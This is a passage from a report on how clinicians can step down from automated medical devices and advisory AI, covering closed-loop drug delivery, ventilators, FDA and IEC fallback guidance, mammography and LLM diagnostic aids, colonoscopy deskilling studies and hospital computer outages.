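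A sensor that stays on but gives a false reading is a harder problem. The FDA says that movement, other drugs, and the electric tool surgeons use to seal blood vessels are among the things that can distort the brain signal during surgery. If the interference looks like a patient waking up, the controller will give more anaesthetic to someone who is already deeply asleep. The anaesthetist might notice the drug rate rising for no clinical reason, or the blood pressure falling, since anaesthetics can lower it.

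A second automatic system could hide that clue. FDA discusses a device with two loops, one for the depth of anaesthesia and one for blood pressure, and tells manufacturers to work out how each affects the other. As on the 777, the switches are separate but their effects interact. If the patient had too much anaesthetic, the second loop would give more of the drug that raises blood pressure, so the pressure might look normal. An anaesthetist who then switched off only the blood pressure loop would stop that compensation without correcting the excess anaesthetic. Switching off the anaesthetic loop first would be safer, but the anaesthetist would have to suspect that loop.

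The stage of the operation also matters, because a fixed rate that suits the middle would be wrong while the patient is waking up. A device may use different algorithms for putting the patient to sleep, keeping them asleep and waking them up. FDA recommends that the display show the current mode and any change of mode, to reduce mode confusion.

### Ventilators

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Some ventilators also adjust the proportion of oxygen in that air automatically, using a finger clip that estimates the oxygen saturation of the blood. A clinician who doubts the automatic adjustment can set the oxygen by hand while the machine continues to do the breathing. Like a pilot changing to heading mode, the clinician takes back one complete decision. If the ventilator itself fails, at least one person has to squeeze air into the patient's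 lungs continuously with a bag.

The finger clip measures oxygen saturation indirectly and can become less accurate when saturation is low, which is when the patient most needs a correct dose. The FDA advises manufacturers to establish how closely the clip's estimate matches the true value in the patients who will use the device. A clinician can check the estimate with a blood sample, as an insulin user does with a fingertip test, but the result takes longer.

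The automation can also hide a patient's decline. Suppose a ventilator raises the oxygen it delivers from 30% to 70% overnight, keeping the patient's saturation at 95%. The saturation alarm does not sound, although the patient's lungs are much worse. FDA warns of this effect. Without the automation, staff might have noticed the deterioration from an alarm or from having to keep raising the dose themselves. Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants.

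Stepping down without checking the oxygen setting would then be dangerous. If a nurse switched to manual and entered the previous evening's 30%, the saturation could fall within minutes. Starting from the current 70% would avoid the drop, as bumpless transfer does in a plant. The nurse would also learn from the rise from 30% to 70% how ill the patient had become. For this patient, a trigger based on the amount of oxygen would have activated hours earlier than one based on saturation. The FDA recommends that devices tell users when they approach their safe operating limits, for example when delivery has been at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target.

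### Drugs that keep acting after the pump stops

After a clinician stops a drug pump, the drug already in the body goes on acting, and some of it may not yet have had its full effect. An autopilot, by contrast, stops moving the controls when the pilot disconnects it. The clinician therefore starts the step-down while a dose that the automation chose is still affecting the patient.

A simple model shows how much the choice of fallback matters. If the body removes a fixed proportion of a drug in each minute, the level after t minutes is

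L = S + (L₀ − S) × 0.5^(t/h)

where L₀ is the level at the start, S is the level the current rate would eventually produce, and h is the drug's half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of it.

Suppose an anaesthetic has a half-life of 10 minutes and the patient needs a level of 100. The controller has just doubled the usual rate because the patient seemed to be waking up, and then the sensor fails. The drug level has not yet risen. All these figures are invented:

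| Fallback | S | Level after 10 minutes | Level after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last rate | 200 | 150 | 175 |
| Return to the usual rate | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stop the pump | 0 | 50 | 25 |

Keeping the last rate gives the patient far too much, because the controller set it as a short correction. If the anaesthetist noticed after 10 minutes and stopped the pump, the level would take almost six minutes to fall from 150 to 100. Stopping the pump immediately could let the patient wake up during surgery. The usual rate works best here, which helps to explain why Safe Basal uses the pump's delivery history rather than its last setting. But if the surgeon had started a more painful part of the operation, the patient might have needed more, and the usual rate would be too low.

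Many real anaesthetics build up in muscle and fat and can take longer to wear off after a long operation. A drug may also take several minutes to act after it reaches the blood, so an anaesthetist who corrects the dose by hand and sees no change may give too much. The plant operators who kept moving valves while their screens were frozen made a similar mistake.

Insulin acts even more slowly. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* combines several trials and reports two cases of severe hypoglycaemia during the closed-loop periods. Both happened about an hour after the wireless connection to the pump failed. The algorithm had already suspended insulin before the failure because it predicted low glucose. One person had been unusually active that day, and the other had accidentally delivered too much insulin while changing the tubing. Both had a history of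 not noticing low glucose, and both recovered.

The researchers pointed to exercise and the accidental dose as likely contributors to the harm, and two cases cannot show that losing automatic control caused it. The cases do show that any fallback has limits. An insulin pump can stop adding insulin but cannot remove it, so a person who already has too much needs sugar. A designer also has to decide whether insulin delivery stays suspended after the connection fails, because returning to the programmed rate would give that person more.

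Re-engagement brings the opposite problem, because the algorithm may have no record of what a person did by hand. Suppose an insulin user in Manual Mode injects four units with a pen and switches the automation back on half an hour later. Her glucose is still high because most of the insulin has yet to act, and if the injection was not recorded, the algorithm may give her more. FDA therefore recommends that the device prompt the user to enter any treatment given by hand before automatic control resumes. It also suggests limiting the total dose over time, including the part to which the body has not yet responded. A cockpit crew check the automation's settings before they re-engage it, and the user of a drug pump would also have to enter any treatment given in the meantime.

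### What regulators and standards ask for

Manufacturers use FDA's guidance when they apply to sell a device in the United States, though it is not binding. When a device enters a fallback mode, it should give the user the reason, the current mode and instructions for intervening. If it was delivering a drug, the user should be able to see how much it gave and how the patient's vital signs changed. This information covers the recent past as well as the present, which should help a clinician rebuild a picture of the patient. Pilots rarely get this much information when their automation hands over control.

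The main international standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 60601-1-10. FDA takes its definition of a fallback mode from this standard and recommends that manufacturers follow the standard's section on fallback modes. In the final draft of an amendment, IEC (2020) requires devices to show the current target, the controller's output, the measured value and any other patient reading the controller uses. For the patient on the ventilator, the output would be the 70% oxygen setting, which the saturation reading alone does not show. The draft also requires that devices be able to log these values and that manufacturers explain in the technical description how the control system works.

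IEC's *EN 60601-1-10:2008* (2008) covers many kinds of controller, including neural networks. FDA's guidance asks manufacturers who use machine learning to describe the model and its training, and advises them to discuss their test plans with the agency. The standard and the guidance may both need updating. The original standard, IEC (2007), reached the stage for revision in January 2026. The US quality rules behind the guidance changed in February, and FDA added a note telling manufacturers to check the new rules.

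FDA also treats the user's loss of awareness and of decision-making skill as hazards of the device. To address them, it mainly recommends training, preferably with simulated failures in which clinicians experience trusting a device too much or losing track of the patient. This could teach them to recognise the problem, but a single course would probably not maintain a rarely used skill for years.

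### The time a person needs

Fallback modes that depend on a person are safe only if that person responds in time. FDA tells manufacturers to consider the user's reaction time, access to the controls and training, but it does not set a maximum response time. The right limit depends on the device. An insulin user may have hours to correct a rate that is slightly too low, while a patient whose ventilator stops may have only minutes.

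The 90-minute limit on the 670G is how long the pump will wait, not a measured recovery time, and the exits after Safe Basal show that people often take longer. An anaesthetist standing beside the patient would presumably respond much faster, but neither the pump's limit nor the exit counts can be used to estimate how much faster.

If a device's instructions rely on the user to recognise a dangerous situation and intervene, FDA wants the manufacturer to test whether users can do so. FDA also recommends collecting data during clinical studies on how people respond to faults, because some errors appear only in real use. In a simulated operating theatre, researchers know exactly when a fault began, but participants may be expecting one.

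Device logs could supply much of this evidence. FDA recommends that devices log every change of mode, including fallbacks, along with the user's inputs and the number of times a clinician intervened. If the log also records times, a manufacturer can calculate how long the user took to act after a fallback began. This would not measure whether the user understood the situation, since a clinician can silence an alarm within seconds without knowing what is wrong with the patient.

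## What stepping down would mean for AI that advises clinicians

Advisory AI gives a clinician a finding, score, draft or recommendation, but it has no control for the clinician to take over, as a nurse takes over the oxygen setting when switching a ventilator to manual. A radiologist who reads a mammogram (a breast X-ray) with AI already decides whether the woman needs more tests. If the radiologist switches the AI off, they lose its advice and resume mental work it was doing, such as searching the whole image.

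A radiologist who uses AI also gets little feedback. A pilot who selects a heading sees the turn begin within seconds, but a radiologist who overlooks a cancer may learn of it weeks or years later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) needed 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers that readers and an AI system had missed at five British screening services. A radiologist can therefore rarely watch until the AI does what she predicted before re-engaging it, though this is a sensible test in a cockpit.

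Clinicians can lose track of a patient's condition even without AI. An ophthalmologist's essay in Harvard Medicine (2019) lists glaucoma, retinal detachment and infection inside the eye among the diagnoses that eye doctors miss most, although a first-year resident would recognise all three. Clinicians can also lose track of what the AI is doing. A radiologist may understand the images but not why the AI has started flagging scans it used to pass. A doctor who has approved AI-drafted notes all afternoon may lose track of both, and no longer know which symptoms the patient mentioned and which the software added.

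Using less AI helps directly only when a doctor is confused about the tool. A doctor who has lost track of the patient's condition has to go back to the patient and the test results. An AI summary might help with that, much as an autopilot can help a disoriented pilot.

### Steps for a mammography tool

In many screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, AI in Sweden's MASAI trial first scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

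Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a German tool that tagged clearly normal examinations in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" that stayed hidden until the radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious. If the AI had rated that examination highly suspicious, the safety net then showed an alert and marked the region. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination.

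The steps below are a construction from these existing arrangements. Neither study used them as a recovery procedure.

| Step | What the AI does | What the radiologists do |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts first | Scores every examination | One or two of them read it, depending on the score |
| AI after the clinician's own reading | Gives an alert if it disagrees with a normal reading | Two of them read every examination and commit to a finding first |
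| AI on request | Analyses an examination when asked | Two of them read everything and choose when to consult the AI |
| AI off | Nothing | Two of them read everything and discuss suspicious findings |

The German tool combined the first two steps, with a tag before the reading and a safety net after it. A radiologist who doubted the tool could hide the tags and keep the safety net, if the software allowed it. The tags may have affected how carefully radiologists looked. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on unclassified ones, though the tagged ones were presumably also easier.

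The safety net is worth keeping for as long as possible. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of its 2,233 alerts that they saw, and 204 of the women in those accepted cases had cancer. In each of these 204 cases, a radiologist had first judged the images unsuspicious, although the second reader might have caught some of the cancers anyway.

Ong and colleagues write that very few clinical algorithms truly work independently. In MASAI, the AI's score determined whether a woman's images got a second reader, but a radiologist still read every examination. Eisemann and colleagues modelled a more automated service, in which nobody reads the examinations tagged as normal, 56.7% of the total. They estimated that this service would still find 16.7% more cancers than one without AI and recall 15% fewer women for tests. But it would miss cancers like the 20 that radiologists in the AI group found despite a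 "normal" tag. To step down, the service would first have to find people to read more than half of its mammograms.

### Steps for a language model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can suggest diagnoses or draft the notes of a consultation. The same four steps could apply to both uses:

| Step | Diagnosis | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts first | The doctor sees the model's list before making her own | The model drafts the note and the doctor corrects it |
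| AI after the clinician's own work | The doctor commits to a diagnosis, then compares | The doctor writes the note and the model looks for omissions |
| AI on request | The doctor asks one specific question | The doctor asks for help with one passage |
| AI off | The doctor uses reference works and colleagues | The doctor writes the note alone |

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested the first two arrangements for diagnosis in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The others extend the same idea and were also constructed for this report.

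The case for having the doctor write the note first is that AI drafts can contain mistakes. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and found that documentation quality improved, but factual error rates were about 26–36%. A doctor who cannot tell which statements in a draft came from the patient should stop using drafts before signing another note, because colleagues will rely on it later.

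For diagnosis, the second step has a hidden weakness, because the doctor's answer may influence the model's. This seems to have happened in a study by Everett and colleagues, even though they told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model had seen only the case, its list contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same case 3% of the time.

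A doctor who moves to this step to check the tool could therefore mistake a repeated opinion for independent confirmation. As on the 777, changing one setting also changes how another part behaves. The doctor can avoid this mistake by opening a new conversation and entering only the facts of the case. Some participants in the trial entered only the case, against their instructions.

### What each step costs

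In the trial, 70 American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Twenty-seven saw the AI's opinion first. The other 43 answered using ordinary references, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers. Graders scored each answer on the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps, without knowing which group the answer came from.

Doctors scored 75% on average without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's opinion, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored close to 90%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. Among doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's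 opinion improved these decisions in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

The same doctors scored 75% on their first answers and 82% after seeing the AI, so the improvement may partly reflect a second look at the case. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which pools chest X-ray experiments with 227 radiologists, notes the same problem in one of its three designs. A trial could separate the two effects by giving a comparison group a second look without AI.

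It is uncertain how much time stepping down would add in imaging. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) combined studies of radiologists looking for small growths on lung scans. Compared with reading without AI, consulting it after an unaided reading added an average of 78 seconds per scan, while seeing its marks from the start saved 11 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the second estimate was compatible with anything from eight minutes saved to eight minutes added.

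Switching the AI off altogether probably does more harm than stepping it down. Eisemann and colleagues compared 260,739 women whose examinations were read by at least one radiologist using AI with 201,079 women whose radiologists did not use it. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, with similar recall rates. Radiologists used the AI more often for examinations it tagged as normal, which the researchers had to adjust for.

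MASAI avoided that problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This shows that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on that measure, but not that it was better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support led to 29% more detected cancers and 44% less reading work for radiologists. A service that had reduced its staffing to match would have to do almost 80% more reading if it returned to its old system.

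How much stepping down would reduce detection also depends on the reader's experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers detected 69% of aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) without AI and all of them with it. With AI, they also correctly cleared fewer healthy patients (66% instead of 81%), though this drop could be due to chance. Very experienced readers detected almost as many aneurysms without AI as with it, so stepping down would reduce their detection much less.

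A rough calculation shows how sure a doctor should be that the model is faulty before stepping down. Suppose that when the model works properly, doctors score as they did in Everett's trial. When it is faulty, suppose they score 55% if they see its advice before judging the case themselves and 65% if they see it afterwards. The 55% and 65% are invented.

Switching the model off then gains 20 points if it is faulty and loses 10 if it isn't, so it is worth doing only if the chance of a fault is above one in three. Moving the model to second place gains 10 points if it is faulty and loses 3 if it isn't, so it is worth doing if the chance of a fault is above about 23%. The smaller step therefore makes sense at a lower level of suspicion.

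None of these studies tested a step-down. The doctors in Everett's trial worked in a fixed order from the start, and nobody asked them to change it after losing trust in the model.

### A copilot without declared limits

Ong and colleagues recommend that clinicians develop an "operational understanding" of their AI. A doctor should be able to see which factors raised a risk score or which part of an image led to a finding, but would not need to know how a neural network works. This understanding would help the doctor decide when to use the AI and when to disengage it.

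They also propose treating AI as a "digital copilot" rather than an autopilot. The clinician remains in command and takes responsibility for the overall judgement, while the AI contributes speed and consistency. They prefer to combine a high level of automation with a high degree of clinician control. Stepping down can still fit this arrangement as a temporary way back to the partnership, but not as a normal way of working.

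A human copilot may notice what the other pilot has missed, but a language model that repeats the doctor's own diagnosis cannot. The model should therefore produce its opinion without seeing the doctor's, even if the doctor reads the model's opinion only after making a diagnosis.

Ong and colleagues also want clinicians to practise in simulations where the AI fails, so that they learn when to trust, question or override it, and to discuss their decisions afterwards. The European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. Some eye surgeons similarly rehearse a rare complication of cataract surgery, but usually not as part of a regular programme. Ong and colleagues also suggest unannounced breaks from AI.

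Ong and colleagues contrast generative AI with aircraft automatic landing systems. A landing system has a certified maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it beyond that limit. A language model can give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, and the reasons it gives may not be valid. They leave open whether engineers can build generative AI that communicates its uncertainty and stays within defined boundaries.

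Imaging tools can come closer to the aviation model. Kelly and colleagues planned for a second human reader to take the cases their mammography system could not process, including those outside its intended use. This is in effect a fallback mode for one patient at a time. But the system's performance could also change on cases it processed normally, without any signal to the user.

### What could trigger a step-down

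Kelly and colleagues found an example when they ran the system silently at two London screening services, where its results did not affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold using mammograms from 2016. In 2023, it recommended recalling far more women than the human first readers did. After about two weeks they raised the threshold:

| Service | AI recall rate before | First reader before | AI recall rate after | First reader after |
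|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The system still distinguished cancers from normal images about as well as before, so the problem was mainly the threshold the team had set. Stepping down would protect patients from such a setting, but engineers would still have to correct it.

A service would quickly notice a change this large, but not a smaller one. Suppose it screens 500 women a week and the AI normally flags 6.5% of them, or about 33. Chance alone would make the weekly number vary between roughly 22 and 43. A rise to 11.3% would produce about 57 flags and stand out in the first week, but a rise to 8% would produce 40, which is within the normal range. Missed cancers are a much worse trigger, because the service would find only about four cancers a week. Kelly and colleagues saw large weekly variation in practice, since the women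 attending also change.

Hospitals could monitor agreement between clinicians and AI instead. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports this agreement by shift across 53,880 scans for blood clots in the lungs, which shows that a hospital can collect such figures during routine work. Falling agreement suggests that the AI, the patients or the clinicians have changed. If agreement rises, the AI may have improved, or the clinicians may have stopped checking it.

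Ong and colleagues suggest monitoring clinicians' agreement with the AI for signs of overreliance and having clinicians read some cases without AI as a baseline. The lung-clot study also recorded whether radiologists had opened a scan before the AI alert arrived and whether they viewed the AI's prediction. These records could help separate independent agreement from agreement after seeing the prediction.

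A run of overrides would be a faster trigger for an individual doctor. If she normally rejects one suggestion in ten, she will reject three in a row by chance about once in 1,000 cases. A run of three in one morning would therefore be a good reason to start making her own diagnosis first. But this trigger works only if she still examines the suggestions closely enough to reject the wrong ones.

If the supplier announces a software update, the hospital knows when to act. It could run the new version without showing clinicians the output, or have them read each case before seeing the output for a few hundred cases. Testing a language model on one familiar case would prove little, because its suggestions vary even when nothing has changed. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of their trial, that participants who entered the same case received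 different suggestions. The hospital would need to run a fixed set of cases several times each.

New equipment should count as a change too. Kelly and colleagues' system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer.

Gathering enough statistics to find a problem may take too long for an unfamiliar patient group. The same study included 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, but too few of them had cancer to establish whether the AI detected cancers as well as the first reader did. A clinic that starts treating a group on which the makers barely tested the tool could begin with the clinician's own reading and increase automation once it has enough results. It would then not depend on a doctor noticing errors that are especially hard to see in that group.

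### Does the comparison with aviation hold?

In *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, Lazarus (2026) argues that the comparison between medical AI and autopilot fails. Lazarus, a psychiatrist, was responding to a doctor who had admired an automatic landing in fog, not to Ong and colleagues. An automatic landing has a fixed runway and predictable physics, but a difficult diagnosis can keep changing, and doctor and patient may disagree about the goal. Investigators can usually trace an aviation automation failure to a known kind of cause, while failures in medicine can also come from fear, money or poor access to care. If AI misses a cancer, it may be unclear whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer is responsible.

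Ong and colleagues accept much of this. They note that patients vary biologically while aircraft are standardised, that patients make their own decisions, and that healthcare's governance may be more fragmented and less well funded. In The Ophthalmologist's *From Autopilot to Copilot* (2026), co-author Josef Huemer defends the comparison by noting that medicine has already borrowed practices such as surgical checklists and incident reporting from aviation. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* also accepts the parallel, and recommends that surgeons maintain their ability to work without AI and be tested on it periodically.

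Medicine's past success in borrowing from aviation doesn't show that this procedure will work, though. A surgical team using a checklist confirms things they can observe, but to step down, a clinician has to recognise a loss of understanding and choose a safer way of working. That is harder for a clinician than for a pilot, who can compare the result with a flight path.

Lazarus also takes a view close to that of Ong and colleagues, preferring the image of a pilot who knows when to trust the instruments and when to question them. The remaining disagreement is about how much of aviation's surrounding system medicine can reproduce. Airlines can write a procedure for each type of aircraft, but clinicians don't share a standard set of equipment. The German sites used mammography machines from five manufacturers, and the British services differed in whether the second reader could see the first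 reader's decision. A step such as "Show the AI after your own reading" might take one click in one hospital and be impossible in another. Each hospital would have to define its steps for each tool, as airlines did when they gave up fixed levels.

### Better explanations instead of less AI

A doctor confused by the AI could ask it to explain its answer before deciding to use it less. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

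Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain answer. Part of the advantage over the plain-answer group may come from better advice, since the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain answer. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the radiologists, the gap between the two groups that used AI was no longer significant.

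Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. Their figures support this in comparison with the list of five, but not with the plain answer. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 80.0% of cases with the list, 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain answer. When the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step explanation contained errors, they still followed the advice in 94.0% of cases. They do not seem to have checked the reasoning very closely, which fits Ong and colleagues' warning that detailed explanations can create unwarranted trust.

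A well-timed prompt might work better. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 doctors diagnose ten written cases, then showed them advice from GPT-5.2. One group received a reminder about responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's. That group was right in 72% of cases, compared with 59% in the control group. Telling doctors at the start that they had full responsibility made almost no difference.

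All the doctors in this experiment had already made their own diagnosis, so the prompt added to that step rather than replacing it. Each group had only 24 doctors. Liu and Wu also warn that people may come to ignore such prompts. The prompt cannot help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake.

Explanations and prompts are worth trying first when a doctor doubts the AI's advice about one patient, because they take little time and preserve the benefit of the AI. They are much less useful when the tool has changed. A radiologist at one of the London services could have found the explanation for each flagged mammogram reasonable without realising that the system was flagging two or three times as many women as the human readers were.

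## How quickly and safely a clinical service could step down

Switching off an AI tool may take only a few minutes, but patient outcomes then depend on how well the clinicians work without it and whether there are enough of them. Researchers have studied unaided skill most directly in colonoscopy, where a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

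### Colonoscopy without AI in four Polish centres

AI for colonoscopy marks possible growths on the screen during the exam. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 as part of a trial. The centres then used the AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.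 Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Colonoscopies | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Unaided doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063 and 0.062), so the adenomas they missed were probably mostly less serious.

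The days without AI resemble a temporary step-down, because the same doctors were still using AI on other days. If the AI caused the fall, a service that switched its tool off for a day could expect its doctors to do worse than they did before they had it.

But the study can't establish the cause. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

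Detection with AI was also lower than unaided detection had been before, although this could be due to chance. Perhaps the doctors had lost so much skill that the AI only partly made up for it. Alternatively, the extra work or a change in the patients may have lowered detection both with and without AI. A comparison with centres that had no AI during the same months would have helped distinguish these explanations.

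### The dispute over deskilling

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a less alarming interpretation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as Budzyń's study. If AI reliably spots growths, doctors may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is missing or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

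Two studies found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after it was gone. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
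|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection differed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may occur while doctors use AI and fade once they stop. If so, a short step-down could be riskier than a permanent one.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a meaningful decline. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change from 30% requires about 1,370 colonoscopies in each phase. The experienced doctors did fewer than 1,100 per phase, and their results are compatible with a fall of about five points. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed.

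*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found that unaided detection did not decline over three years at a Japanese centre with AI in half its rooms. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed this result but noted that the research team included developers of the AI. The editorial also wrongly said that most of the decline in the Polish study occurred among less experienced doctors, when that study included none.

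The Polish result is therefore a reason to measure unaided performance before a service has to rely on it, but the service cannot use the Polish figure in its plans.

### Losing the AI for a day

Even if clinicians keep all their skill, there may be too few of them. Suppose a breast screening service has 400 examinations a day and its radiologists have time for 500 readings (both figures are invented). With AI, 90% of examinations need one reading and 10% need two, as in the MASAI trial, for a total of 440 readings. Without AI, every examination needs two, for a total of 800, which is 300 more than the radiologists have time for.

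One morning the AI is unavailable. The service now needs 360 more readings than usual, or six extra hours of radiologists' time, and has only one hour to spare. It could finish examinations one at a time, with two readings each, or read every examination once before starting on second readings:

| | AI available | AI off, two readings each | AI off, first readings first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings done that day | 440 | 500 | 500 |
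| Examinations finished | 400 | 250 | 100 |
| Examinations delayed | 0 | 150, all unread | 300, all read once |
| Readings left once the AI returns | 0 | 165 | 30 |
| Time to clear them with spare capacity | None | 2.75 days | Half a day |

The second plan finishes fewer examinations that day, but a radiologist has looked at every woman's images. The service can give the 100 most suspicious examinations a second reading. When the AI is working again, it can score the remaining 300, and only about 30 should need another reading.

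This shortcut works only if the service trusts the restored AI and accepts a score that arrives after the first reading. If the service switched the AI off because of a fault it still can't explain, all 300 of the second readings remain, and they would take five days of spare capacity.

If a longer outage keeps the service on the first plan for five days, it will have 750 delayed examinations and need almost 14 working days to catch up after the AI returns. Slower reading would add to the backlog. If radiologists who are used to AI take 20% longer without it, they will finish about 208 examinations on the first day instead of 250.

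A few days' delay probably matters little in routine screening, but it would be dangerous for brain scans of people with a suspected stroke. A service that uses AI to decide which of those scans to read first would need another way to find the urgent ones.

### Delays and errors in hospital computer outages

Evidence about sudden losses comes mainly from failures of whole hospital computer systems. These failures take away records, prescriptions and test results as well as any AI, so they are probably worse than losing one tool. Still, they show how much preparation can help.

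In November 2017, a planned software update in a Swedish county went wrong, and three emergency departments were without electronic records for 96 hours in total. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms (2019), in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, happened to be studying workload there at the time:

| Hospital | Substitute for the electronic patient list | Extra staff | Median stay, normally | Median stay, during the outage |
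|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping | Separate digital list | One team | 3 h 56 min | 4 h 15 min |
| Norrköping | None | One doctor, daytime | 3 h 34 min | 4 h 50 min |
| Motala | Whiteboard | One doctor for triage, daytime | 2 h 47 min | 2 h 51 min |

The whiteboard may have kept patients moving at Motala, though that department was also small enough for staff to see most of what was going on. Even so, the share of high workload ratings there rose from 23% to 41%. Norrköping was too busy to collect ratings. A service that measures only delays could therefore miss a large part of the burden of stepping down.

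Three departments are too few to establish which precaution helped. They also had more than a month's notice of the planned update and had just practised their backup routines when the unplanned part began, so a service with no warning might do worse.

Outages can also cause errors. When the computer system in a London critical care unit failed, staff copied prescriptions onto paper. *A review of prescribing & administration errors* (Mehta, Sloss and colleagues, 2019) reports 26 medication errors and one missing allergy in the charts of 47 patients. Pharmacists had double-checked some of the charts, but not consistently. The review *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* reports that surgical patients exposed to an outage spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards.

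A planned outage can be much easier to manage. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that shut its system down from 2:00 to 3:30 a.m., with an emergency prescribing system ready. Staff issued only 22 prescriptions, and each took just under 19 minutes on average to complete. A hospital can schedule a drill for a quiet hour, but a good result at 2 a.m. is weak evidence of how staff would manage on a busy Monday morning.

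Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand payment, are the extreme case. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) matched attacks on US hospitals with insurance claims for Medicare patients. According to the results quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), hospitals treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%.

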